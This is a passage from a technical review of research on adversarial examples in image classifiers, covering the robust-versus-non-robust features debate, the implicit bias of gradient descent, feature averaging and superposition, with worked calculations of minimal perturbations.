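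Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues explained in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) why this counts against treating adversarial examples as mere malfunctions. Suppose the first network gave a large weight to a quirk that predicts nothing in new photographs. An attacker could exploit the quirk, and a second network could learn it from the perturbed images, but the quirk would not help the second network classify clean test images. The second network did classify clean test images well, so the perturbations must have contained something that also occurs in untouched photographs.

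Eric Wallace, one of the commenters, suggested that the second network might just be learning to imitate the first. Engstrom and colleagues answered that it can't be copying weights, because the experiment works across architectures, and that if it is copying features, that is their own hypothesis. This seems right, because imitating features that didn't generalise wouldn't produce 43.7% accuracy. But the experiment shows only that the second network can learn these features when someone attaches labels to them. It doesn't measure how much an ordinary network depends on them.

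The same idea explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar data should pick up similar fragile features, and a perturbation that reverses a feature should fool every network that uses it. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the shifted-label images they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those images.

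### Adversarial examples with nothing to learn from

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks. He trained one ResNet18 as the target and ten more from different random starting weights. Each step of his attack lowered the sum of two losses: the target network's loss for the wrong class and the other ten networks' average loss for the correct class. The resulting image fools the target network, but the others still classify it correctly.

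With ε = 8/255, this attack succeeded against the target network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as ordinary PGD. On a separately trained network, PGD's examples produced the intended wrong class 52.1% of the time, while Nakkiran's did so 0.8% of the time. He then repeated the shifted-label experiment. A network trained on PGD's examples classified 23.7% of clean images correctly. One trained on his examples classified 2.5% correctly and gave the shifted label for 75.9%, which means it had learned from the visible content.

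So there is a second kind of adversarial example, which is specific to one set of weights and useless for training a new network. Attackers can easily find these examples if they look for them. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this and pointed out that it fits their account of transfer, since a new network learned nothing from the perturbations that failed to transfer.

Nakkiran's control run also complicates their claim that the shifted-label result is a sign that networks can prefer fragile features to visible ones. With ordinary PGD in L∞, Nakkiran's network gave the shifted label more often than the correct one, 40.4% against 23.7%. With an L2 budget of 2.5, the correct label was ahead, as in their experiment, but only narrowly. The preference must depend on the attack and the network used, so their result of 43.7% correct against 16.2% shifted is not a general measure of it.

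Nakkiran also built a data set with no fragile features. Each image is all black or all white, coded as −1 and +1, with noise of up to 0.1 on every pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand perturbations of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images, and after a single pass through the data it was robust. Once it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. To give one black image a different label from the black images around it, a network has to change its scores steeply over a short distance, so a small perturbation can also flip its answer on the neighbouring images.

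His most basic objection was to the definition. For any robust feature, one can construct another function that agrees with it on all the data but changes sharply right next to each data point. This function counts as a useful, non-robust feature under the formal definition. Every data set therefore has non-robust features, and we learn nothing about CIFAR-10 from the fact that it has them. Goh gave a similar example, the sum of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one.

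Engstrom and colleagues conceded that the definition allows such mixtures of useful and useless parts, but argued that the experiment rules them out. In the shifted-label set, an attack on a mixture would reverse only its useless part. The useful part would then be paired with the wrong label, and a network trained on that set would fail on clean images. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definitions capture, and that claim still has no satisfactory definition.

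Nakkiran used the published numbers to work out what the experiment also implies for security. An attacker could perturb every CIFAR-10 training image within an L2 budget of 0.5 and leave all the labels correct. By the symmetry of the classes, a network trained on those images should give shifted labels to about 43.7% of clean images, calling cats birds and dogs deer.

### Do the features survive a change of training method?

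A feature that helps in one kind of training may not help in another. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 with the matching procedure described above and trained networks on them in four ways. One was supervised, with labels. The other three were self-supervised, so the network learned from images alone. In contrastive learning it gives similar activations to two altered copies of one picture, in masked image modelling it fills in hidden patches, and in diffusion it removes added noise. Li and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on the original images.

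By this measure, the robust images scored at least 0.79 under every method, while the non-robust images scored as low as 0.31. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the non-robust images scored 0.65 under supervised training and 0.07 under contrastive learning, while the robust images scored 0.88 and 0.78. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method. They compared these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in training images to steer a network's answers.

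The comparison is misleading in one respect, because non-robust features help a network classify unaltered photographs, where a planted mark doesn't occur. The low scores also have a less damaging explanation. Each non-robust image still looks mostly like its random starting image, so a network trained without labels is unlikely to learn a faint pattern from another picture. The result may show that non-robust features are hard to learn without labels, but they could still predict the label well.

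The measurements do limit how well this account explains transfer. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples passed easily between three architectures with supervised training but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Learning from the same images is therefore not enough to make two networks share weaknesses, and they apparently have to be trained for the same purpose as well.

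Li and colleagues also tested training on the robustified images with AutoAttack, a stronger attack than PGD. In one comparison with ε = 4/255 in L∞, supervised training on these images gave a robust accuracy of 12.4% under AutoAttack and 14.4% under PGD, so PGD's weakness explains little of the apparent robustness. But adversarial training does far better, and robust accuracy was only 0.2% with the worst of the four training methods. They inferred that fragile patterns in the data can't be the only reason networks are vulnerable.

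### Fragile parts of visible things

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) proposed that many non-robust features are small parts of meaningful patterns rather than statistical accidents, even though the images made with a standard network look like noise to a person. For example, a network may recognise a dog partly by the fine texture of its nose. That texture is a real feature of dogs, but a small perturbation can erase or imitate it.

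They tested the idea by combining the two earlier experiments. They trained networks on the attacker's labels, so that only non-robust features could help on clean images. They then tested the networks on robustified images, in which only robust features should predict the label. If the two kinds of features had nothing in common, the networks should do no better than chance. With shifted labels, they should do worse than chance, because they had learned to connect visible content with the wrong class.

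Networks trained on randomly chosen labels scored 21% to 23% on robustified CIFAR-10 images, where chance is 10%. Networks trained on shifted labels scored only 11% to 14%, and they are the better test because leaked robust features can't help them. The result was clearer on the nine-class version of ImageNet, at 22% to 24%, where chance is 11%. This is decent evidence that the two kinds of feature overlap, but weak evidence of how much.

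Springer and colleagues also found that networks share robust features more than fragile ones. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 58.3% of test images made by matching another ordinary network's activations, and 79.9% of those made with a network adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 1/16. They reasoned that attacks on slightly robust networks should therefore transfer better, and their experiments confirmed this. Attacks meant to produce a chosen wrong class hardly transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 but transferred far more often from one adversarially trained at about 1/16. Shared features therefore seem to explain why attacks transfer, though the most widely shared features are not the most fragile.

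### Separating features from bugs

The dispute left open how many adversarial examples are of each kind. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford and colleagues proposed a way to separate bugs, which don't change the features of the data, from attacks that do. Unlike an attack that exploits a quirk of one network, a change to a real feature should also affect other networks trained on the same data.

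To score an attack on one network, they trained four more with the same architecture and method but different random starting weights, and averaged the four networks' class probabilities. They compared this average for the original and adversarial images using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. They then divided the result by the average distance between clean images of the two classes involved. At a score of 1, the other networks respond to the adversarial image as if it were an ordinary picture of another class. At a score near 0, they hardly respond to the change, so the perturbation is a bug.

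Crawford and colleagues checked the score against two properties that a real feature should have. One is that a network should be able to learn from it. In their version of the relabelling experiment, a network trained on ordinary attacks correctly classified 62.0% of clean images when the training labels were random and 33.4% when they were shifted. For attacks built by Nakkiran's method, which score low, the figures were 11.3% and 7.8%.

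A real feature should also survive the random changes applied to images in training, which here were flips, crops, slight rotations and colour shifts. At ε = 16/255, ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time after such changes. About 86% of the non-transferring examples went back to the correct label, and only 4% kept the attacker's.

They then ran PGD for 100 steps against four kinds of ResNet50 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10.

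| Training | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% | – | – |
| Sharpness-aware | 27.8% | 16.2% | 3.8% | 0.2% | – | – |
| Ordinary, on robustified images | – | 40.3% | 30.9% | 9.6% | – | – |
| Adversarial, at 8/255 | – | – | 42.8% | 36.6% | 24.5% | 3.5% |

For an ordinary network, most of the successful attacks at a perturbation budget of 1/255 are bugs, but almost none are at the usual budget of 8/255. Crawford and colleagues explain that bugs often need a smaller perturbation than features do, but once the budget is large enough to change features, the gradient mostly leads the attack to features.

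The table records only the adversarial examples that PGD found, and others existed. Nakkiran's attack found a bug for nearly every image at 8/255, the budget at which PGD used almost none. If someone removed every fragile feature from an ordinary network, PGD might well turn to the bugs. The last row of the table, for an adversarially trained network, suggests that this can happen in practice. Crawford and colleagues say that adversarial training also protects against bugs, and at small budgets it does reduce them. But at 8/255 the attack still lowered the network's accuracy from 87.8% to 61.6%, and over a third of the successful attacks scored below 0.10. That comes to roughly one test image in ten. On SVHN, a dataset of house number photos, only 9.4% of successful attacks scored that low, so how far adversarial training removes bugs seems to depend on the data.

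The score could also count a flaw as a feature, because four networks of one architecture might share a flaw that isn't in the data. It would count a real pattern as a bug if only the attacked network had learned it. Crawford and colleagues expect features and bugs to lie on a continuum, and they warn that the method is unsuitable where repeated training runs give very different networks.

### What happens when training removes bugs

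Adversarial examples that are bugs turn out to sit in unusual places. When Crawford and colleagues added random noise to one, the network's loss for the attacker's label rose steeply, whereas around clean images and feature-based attacks the loss changed more gently. They therefore tried sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also work well. For weights θ it minimises the average of

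max over ‖v‖ < r of L(θ + v, x, c)

This resembles adversarial training, except that the perturbation v applies to the weights and the image stays as it is.

At a perturbation size of 1/255, SAM cut the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. At 3/255, robust accuracy was only 7.5% with SAM and 3.7% without it, and at 8/255 it was below 1% in both cases. Earlier work had suggested that SAM helps because it makes networks learn more robust features. Crawford and colleagues measured the smallest L2 perturbation that changed the features a network used, and it averaged 0.38 with or without SAM, compared with 1.61 with adversarial training.

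This comes close to testing whether one suspected cause matters, because SAM reduced that cause and apparently left the other alone. Having fewer bugs helped against the smallest perturbations but hardly at all against those of the usual size. The gains may be overstated, since Crawford and colleagues measured them only with PGD.

They also re-examined the robustified images. At 3/255, ordinary training on such images gave a robust accuracy of 42.2%, against 83.2% for adversarial training. At 8/255 the figures were 2.0% and 61.6%. Li and colleagues had taken this kind of gap to mean that robust features alone can't protect a network. If bugs explained the gap, most successful attacks on the network trained on robustified images should score low. But at 8/255 over 90% of them scored above 0.10, so the network had gone back to using fragile features.

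Crawford and colleagues confirmed this by using that network as the filter for a second round of robustified images. The new images looked like the random images they started from, as they do when the filter is an ordinary network. They explain this using the overlap that Springer and colleagues described. If a robust feature is made up of many fragile ones, any image with the robust feature also contains the fragile ones, and a network can learn those instead during ordinary training. Imperfect filtering would produce the same result, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

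### What remains of the original claim

Ilyas and colleagues argued that fixing bugs will not be enough to eliminate vulnerability, because networks would still learn fragile features that help with accuracy. The SAM result supports this. Their original paper also said that vulnerability is "a direct result" of sensitivity to features that generalise well, which is false as a statement about all adversarial examples. In the later discussion, they said they had not meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs, or that the data set alone is responsible.

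The relabelling experiment has held up best. Nakkiran reproduced it, as did Crawford and colleagues, and although accuracy was lower with shifted labels, it was still well above chance. Superposition is another possible explanation for the result, but any explanation has to account for how a network learns to classify clean photographs from labels that match only the perturbations. In ordinary networks at a perturbation limit of 8/255, PGD relies almost entirely on changes that other networks also respond to, so fragile features are a good candidate for the main cause of adversarial examples in that setting.

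The robustified images are now much weaker evidence than they once were. Engstrom and colleagues used them as a counterexample to any theory that blames a standard ingredient of training, such as the architecture or gradient descent, regardless of the data. They argued that a network with all the standard ingredients became robust when only the data changed. This argument holds for L2 perturbations of 0.25, where robust accuracy was 48%, but it is hard to maintain at 8/255, where robust accuracy was 2%.

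Even where fragile features cause the vulnerability, their presence in the data doesn't explain why networks rely on them. In an example from Ilyas and colleagues, a classifier could separate two classes perfectly using only a robust feature. Ordinary training still puts weight on a second, fragile feature that also predicts the label, and the resulting classifier is accurate but easy to attack. Adversarial training on the same data produces a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

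## Does gradient descent settle on fragile solutions when robust ones exist?

A large network can fit the same training data in many ways, and which one it learns depends on the training algorithm. Gradient descent systematically tends toward some solutions over others, and researchers call this tendency its implicit bias because it isn't written into the loss. They usually credit this bias for the fact that networks with more weights than training images still do well on new images. Since 2022, several papers have proved that in simple cases the same bias produces fragile networks, even though a robust network could fit the data just as well.

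### What training maximises

Most of the proofs concern two-layer networks. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries of the input x, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise (the ReLU rule). The network's score f(x) is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, and its sign gives the class, y = +1 or −1.

The usual losses never quite reach zero, so the weights keep growing even after the network classifies every training point correctly. Scaling them all up changes no answers, and only their proportions matter. Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) worked out where the proportions settle under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They approach a stationary point of the problem

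minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ · f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point i

where θ lists all the weights and constants. Roughly, training looks for the smallest weights that still give every training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side. A stationary point need not be the true minimum.

Smaller weights make a linear classifier more robust, because its score changes more slowly and its boundary lies further from the data. A network with hidden neurons can have small weights and still have a boundary close to the data. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, give an example with d training points in d dimensions. Point i has the value √d in coordinate i and zero everywhere else, and half of the points belong to each class.

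One network that fits these points has one neuron per point, and neuron i activates only when coordinate i exceeds √d/2. A perturbation must have length at least √d/2 (about 28 for d = 3,072) to change the network's classification of a training point.

Halving the neurons' weights and dropping the constants gives a network that still scores every training point exactly +1 or −1. Its weights are smaller, so it is the better network by the standard above. But each neuron now responds to any positive value in its coordinate, so an attacker can activate all the opposite class's neurons at once by raising each of that class's d/2 coordinates a tiny amount. A perturbation of length √2, or about 1.4, brings the score to zero however large d is.

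### The theorems

Vardi and colleagues proved a general version of this for m training points of length √d that are nearly orthogonal, with a fair share in each class. A network exists that withstands perturbations proportional in size to √d, but at every stationary point that gradient flow can reach, a perturbation of order √(d/m) changes the network's classification. The same perturbation, up to its sign, works on all the training points. It depends only on the data, so it also works on every two-layer network that gradient flow might produce from them, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Adding neurons doesn't help, although other theorems show that robustness can require many parameters.

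The theorem covers only the training points, and it allows at most about d/3 of them if they are exactly at right angles, or roughly √d if they are random. Vardi and colleagues went well past this limit in experiments, with up to about 31,600 random points in 1,000 dimensions. At least 92% of the points had scores close to the minimum, and one short perturbation flipped all of those. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. However, they trained until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, far beyond normal practice.

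*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new data. The inputs come from k clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. Given at least k · ln²(d) training points (about 64 per cluster for d = 3,072), the trained network classifies new points almost perfectly, so it hasn't overfitted in any ordinary sense. Perturbations of order √(d/k) can still make it misclassify them, although there is a network with k neurons that withstands any perturbation up to √d/8. If the clusters are tight, even copying the label of the nearest training point is robust to perturbations of order √d.

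These networks are fragile because they behave like a linear classifier near the data. They are sensitive to the directions of all k clusters, so an attacker can push an input a little along each one. A robust network is sensitive only to the direction of the cluster that the input belongs to.

### Feature averaging

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that each hidden neuron trained on such data learns the average of all the cluster centres in one class. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved this in a similar setting and argued that it is one of the main reasons deep networks are fragile.

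Suppose there are k centres μ₁, …, μₖ, exactly at right angles and of length √d, with half in each class. The averaging network has the score

f(x) = ReLU( Σ₊ μⱼ·x / d ) − ReLU( Σ₋ μⱼ·x / d )

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are sums over the centres of the positive and negative class. At a positive centre the first term is 1 and the second is 0. The attacker subtracts t times every positive centre and adds t times every negative one. The first term falls to 1 − tk/2, the second rises to tk/2, and they meet at t = 1/k. The perturbation consists of k pieces of length √d/k at right angles, so its total length is √(d/k).

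A network can be much more robust if it responds to each centre separately, but giving each centre its own neuron isn't enough. It also has to suppress weak responses, as in Vardi and colleagues' example, for instance by squaring each neuron's output. An attacker then gains little by spreading the perturbation over many centres, and the smallest perturbation that changes the classification goes halfway to a single centre of the other class. Centres are √(2d) apart, so its length is √(d/2). The table gives the distances for d = 3,072.

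| Network | Distance to a wrong answer | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the centres | √(d/k) | 17.5 | 5.5 |
| One neuron per centre | √(2d/(k + 2)) | 22.6 | 7.8 |
| One neuron per centre, outputs squared | √(d/2) | 39.2 | 39.2 |

Gradient descent finds the averaging network because nothing pushes the neurons to specialise. When the weights start close to zero, so do all the scores, and every training point pulls on the weights equally hard. A neuron that counts towards the positive class moves towards the positive clusters and away from the negative ones. Soon it responds to all of the positive clusters, and they go on pulling it equally. Li and colleagues analysed this process for ordinary gradient descent and showed that, after a finite number of steps, clean accuracy is almost perfect and robust accuracy at a radius of order √(d/k) is almost zero.

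The proof needs d to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, and it needs a tiny learning rate and tiny starting weights. The effect occurs more broadly than the proof covers. In simulations with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, the neurons still averaged the cluster centres when the centres' lengths differed by more than a factor of two, and raising the number of samples from 1,000 to 50,000 didn't prevent this. But the averaging did depend on a small learning rate and small starting weights, and it isn't obvious that networks in normal use meet these conditions.

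To look for averaging in a real network, Li and colleagues took a ResNet18 already trained on CIFAR-10 and replaced its last layer with a small two-layer network. They used the average activations for each of the ten classes as the cluster centres. When they trained the new layers to tell the first five classes from the last five, each neuron's weights pointed about equally towards all five classes on its side. When they trained them on all ten labels, each group of neurons lined up with a single class. This confirms the theory for the last layers, where earlier training had already separated the classes into something like clusters, but it doesn't show that the layers below do any averaging.

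### Finer labels

The ten-label result suggests that labelling each training point with its cluster could help, because the network then has to tell the clusters apart. Li and colleagues proved that, with these labels, gradient descent aligns each neuron with one cluster's centre. Adding up the predicted probabilities of the clusters in each class then gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of order √d, the best possible up to a constant factor.

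A network can fit the finer labels without being robust. Li and colleagues constructed one that fits all the cluster labels with near-zero loss, but perturbations of order √(d/k) can make it fail. Each of its neurons adds the sum of all the centres in the class to its own centre. Gradient descent doesn't converge to this network, so its implicit bias favours robustness here. Whether the algorithm finds a robust or a fragile solution depends on which labels it is trained to fit.

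They also trained ResNet18 networks from scratch on real images, separating odd from even handwritten digits and the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. In both cases, training on all ten labels and then merging the answers into two classes gave higher robust accuracy than training on two labels. They measured this with standard PGD, so some of the gain might disappear under a stronger attack.

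Still, ordinary CIFAR-10 training already uses ten labels, and the ordinarily trained WideResNet that Salvatore and colleagues describe has 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. To help at that perturbation budget, finer labels must be more detailed than the class labels. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which labels for the parts of objects made image classifiers more robust.

### Directions that the data never use

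Photographs hardly vary along most directions in pixel space. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) calculated in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that 216 of the 3,072 dimensions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. They studied the extreme case, in which the data don't vary at all along ℓ of the d directions.

Each step of gradient descent changes a hidden neuron's weights by a combination of the training inputs. In directions where all the inputs are zero, the weights therefore never change, and they keep their random starting values for good. No training point reveals this, but an attacker can push an input in those directions and the neurons will respond. If a of the m hidden neurons are active at a given input, the gradient of the score along the unused directions is at least

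√( aℓ / 2md )

with high probability. With half the neurons active and 90% of the directions unused, this is about 0.47. The inputs in this setting have a length of about √d, or 55, and training effectively stops while the scores of the hardest points are still small, so a comparatively short perturbation should change the answer. Melamed and colleagues proved that one exists, and that a single direction works for every input. That proof requires many more unused directions than neurons. With 3,072 inputs, it covers fewer than ten neurons, though the bound on the gradient has no such restriction.

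They also proved that two changes to training reduce the gradient. One is to start with smaller weights. If their variance is about 1/d² instead of the usual 1/d, the gradient along the unused directions is at most 1/√d, and changing the answer should take a perturbation of order √d. The other is L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty of ½λ‖w‖² to the loss. With a learning rate of η, it multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ at every step. To get the same bound for d = 3,072, they must shrink by a factor of about 78, which takes some 44,000 steps if ηλ is 0.0001. (The same penalty also encourages low-rank representations, which may create a weakness of their own.)

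Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in a three-layer network on handwritten digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Attacks along directions outside those 32 dimensions then needed larger perturbations, as did unrestricted attacks, but attacks within the 32 dimensions were almost as easy as before.

Leftover weights and averaged centres are different flaws. Leftover weights vary randomly between networks, so a perturbation that exploits them should not transfer, and it contains nothing that would help another network classify clean images. Such a perturbation resembles the bugs that Nakkiran constructed in both respects. The perturbations in Frei and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, are sums of real cluster centres and do transfer. Smaller starting weights protect against the first flaw, but Li and colleagues found averaging under conditions that included small starting weights,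 so reducing them is not a general fix.

### What adversarial training removes

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) traces some adversarial examples to contamination of the hidden weights by "dense mixtures". During ordinary training, each neuron's weights accumulate small amounts of many other patterns. The analysis assumes that each input contains only a few of the possible patterns, so most of the contamination has no effect on a clean input, but a perturbation can activate all of it together. The averaging network has an extreme form of the same weakness because its neurons contain only a mixture.

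They argue that adversarial training works by removing these mixtures. For one ReLU network, they proved that ordinary training leaves it vulnerable to perturbations of a certain radius, while adversarial training makes it robust to every perturbation of that radius, even when the training uses only a simple gradient-based attack. No test against particular attacks could give such a strong guarantee, but the proof holds only for their model of the data.

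Li and colleagues' simulations fit this account. Adversarial training on their ten-cluster data worked best with a training radius of 40, close to the theoretical limit of 39. The neurons partly separated the cluster centres, but training with cluster labels separated them more cleanly and made the network slightly more robust.

### When the bias favours robustness

Min and Vidal asked whether a different network design would turn the bias around. In their version, a neuron with weights w outputs

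ReLU(w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹

For an input of length 1, this equals the ordinary output multiplied by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine between w and x. With p = 3, a cosine of 0.1 cuts the output by a factor of 100, so a neuron responds strongly only to inputs that point the same way as its weights. This encourages each neuron to line up with a single cluster and suppresses the weak responses that an attacker would otherwise add up. If the neurons line up, the network withstands perturbations of up to about √(d/2) when the cluster centres have length √d. Min and Vidal conjectured that gradient flow finds this solution, and reported that shallow networks of this kind were also much more robust on real data. In a 2025 follow-up, they proved that gradient flow learns a robust classifier with this design, again for clusters at right angles.

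Even when gradient descent converges to the most robust solution, it may take too long to get close. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a minimal case with two ReLU neurons and two training points, at −1 and +1. The most robust boundary is at 0, and both gradient flow and gradient descent converge to it. But after t steps of gradient descent, the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only like 1/ln(t). In about 10% of successful runs, getting within 0.01 of the best position would take at least 10⁴⁰ steps.

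Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that proofs about gradient flow therefore give a false sense of security, but this seems overstated for this example. By the same formula, such a run gets within 0.1 of the best position after roughly half a million steps, when it has 90% of the possible robustness. They also expect larger networks to be at least as slow, which is plausible, but they haven't proved it.

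### Do the results carry over to large networks?

The theorems rely on assumptions that image networks don't meet. Most cover only two-layer networks and describe where training ends up after unlimited time with infinitely small steps. Real training ends sooner, takes larger steps and often uses other optimisers, such as Adam, whose implicit bias can differ. Melamed and colleagues leave open what happens when the data lie on a curved surface instead of a flat subspace. Nobody has shown that photographs fall into clusters at right angles to one another, and raw photographs don't, because their pixel values are never negative.

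The averaging explanation also predicts much larger perturbations than those that fool ordinary networks. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about a quarter of their range. Rescaling them to a standard deviation of 1 gives an image a length of about √d, like the cluster centres in the theorems. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, an L2 perturbation of 0.25 reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 4.5%. After rescaling, that perturbation has a length of about 1, whereas averaging over ten classes predicts a distance of √(d/10), or 17.5. To bring √(d/k) down to 1, the network would have to average about 3,072 patterns, which is the maximum number of mutually perpendicular directions in the space.

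So averaging over whole classes can't explain why image networks are so fragile, but averaging over thousands of smaller patterns, such as textures and parts of objects, might. Li and colleagues similarly conjecture that real networks combine many localised and individually robust features into one that predicts the label well but is easy to disturb. This would help explain why networks rely on fragile features, since training would be building them from robust ones. Their experiments with two and ten labels are consistent with the conjecture but don't test it for these smaller patterns. A direct test would be to label the parts of objects in a large set of photographs, train one network with the extra labels and one without, and compare the two under AutoAttack and an adaptive attack.

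## Does storing many features in few dimensions create the weakness?

In this section, a "feature" is a concept that a layer represents by a direction. A layer that uses superposition has more features than dimensions, so their directions overlap. It can usually still tell its features apart, unlike the averaging network, which can't tell apart the clusters within a class. But several researchers suspect that attackers exploit the overlap.

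### How overlapping directions interfere

Suppose a layer with m dimensions represents M features by directions v₁, …, v_M, each of length 1. An input in which feature i has strength aᵢ produces the activations h = Σ aᵢvᵢ. Later layers can read off feature j by taking the dot product of h with its direction:

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), where the sum runs over all i ≠ j

The first term is the strength of feature j, and the sum is the interference from the other features. Interference disappears if all the directions are at right angles, but m dimensions allow only m such directions. If the angles only need to be close to right angles, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with m.

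Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features x into fewer hidden numbers, h = Wx, and then reconstruct the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). One network had five features and two hidden numbers. When the features were usually present, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon.

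Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart. If one feature is present with strength 1, its two neighbours give readings of cos 72° = 0.31, and the two features further away give cos 144° = −0.81. The ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, and a constant b of −0.31 cancels the neighbours' positive readings. Only the feature that is present keeps a reading, which is 0.69 instead of 1. This filter can fail when several features are present together, but sparse features rarely are.

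An attacker can make it happen. On ordinary inputs, most of the interference terms are zero and the rest partly cancel, whereas an attacker can change many features slightly so that all their contributions to one reading have the same sign. If the changes to the features have a total L2 length of ε, the reading of feature j can move by as much as

ε · √( Σ (vⱼ·vᵢ)² ), where the sum now includes i = j

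The square root is 1 when the feature directions don't overlap. If M directions are spread evenly over m dimensions, it is √(M/m), which is about 1.58 for the pentagon's five features in two dimensions. The squared error an attacker can cause should therefore grow in proportion to the number of features per dimension.

Elhage and colleagues' measurements fit this calculation, although the calculation leaves out the ReLU. They let each attack change the input by up to a tenth of the average input's length. Gradient search failed when the features were very sparse, because a ReLU that outputs zero gives the search no gradient to follow, so they calculated the attacks from a formula instead. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data wouldn't remove the weakness, because the best network of this size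 for sparse data uses superposition. But Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

### The best attack on a compressed classifier

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which input change best exploits the overlap. Their classifier's encoder is a matrix E that turns the input x into a shorter list of numbers, h = Ex. The score for class c is w_c·h, where w_c is the class's readout direction.

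An attacker who wants to turn class j into class k has to raise the difference between the two scores. A perturbation δ changes h by Eδ, so it changes the difference by

(w_k − w_j)·Eδ = [Eᵀ(w_k − w_j)]·δ

For a perturbation of fixed length, this is largest when δ points in the same direction as the list in square brackets. The best attack is therefore

δ ∝ Eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

The attack changes input i in proportion to vᵢ·(w_k − w_j), where vᵢ is the i-th column of E. If each class has one input and the classes' directions are at right angles to each other, the attack changes only the inputs for classes j and k. If the directions overlap, it also changes the inputs for other classes.

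In a simple example, a network has five inputs, one for each class, and the true class is the one with the largest input. The network compresses the inputs into two hidden numbers, h, using five directions, v₁ to v₅, spaced 72° apart. It uses the same directions to compute the class scores from h. If the input is (1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3), the 0.3 that all the inputs share cancels out because the five directions add up to zero. This leaves h = 0.7v₁, so the network correctly gives class 1 the highest score.

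To get class 2 instead, the attacker computes Eᵀ(v₂ − v₁) = (−0.69, 0.69, 1.12, 0, −1.12), which has length 1.86. The scores of classes 1 and 2 differ by 0.48, so a perturbation of length 0.48/1.86 = 0.26 in this direction makes them equal.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Perturbation | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.16 | 0 | −0.16 |
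| New input | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Original score | 0.70 | 0.22 | −0.57 | −0.57 | 0.22 |
| New score | 0.46 | 0.46 | −0.18 | −0.57 | −0.18 |

Changing the inputs any further makes the network answer "class 2", though class 1 still has by far the largest input. The biggest changes are to the inputs for classes 3 and 5, though neither is the original answer or the new one. Raising the input for class 3 pushes the network toward "class 2" because class 3's direction is fairly close to class 2's and points away from class 1's.

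With five hidden numbers and five directions at right angles, the attacker would have to lower the first input by 0.35 and raise the second by 0.35, a perturbation of length 0.50, which is nearly twice as long. Both inputs would then be 0.65. Any further change in the same direction would make the network predict class 2, but class 2 would also be the true class, so the result wouldn't be an adversarial example.

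A perfectly robust rule exists for these data, namely to pick the largest input. No linear network with two hidden numbers can compute it. (The feature compression theorem also concerns what a classifier loses by keeping fewer numbers than it receives.)

### Tests in small networks

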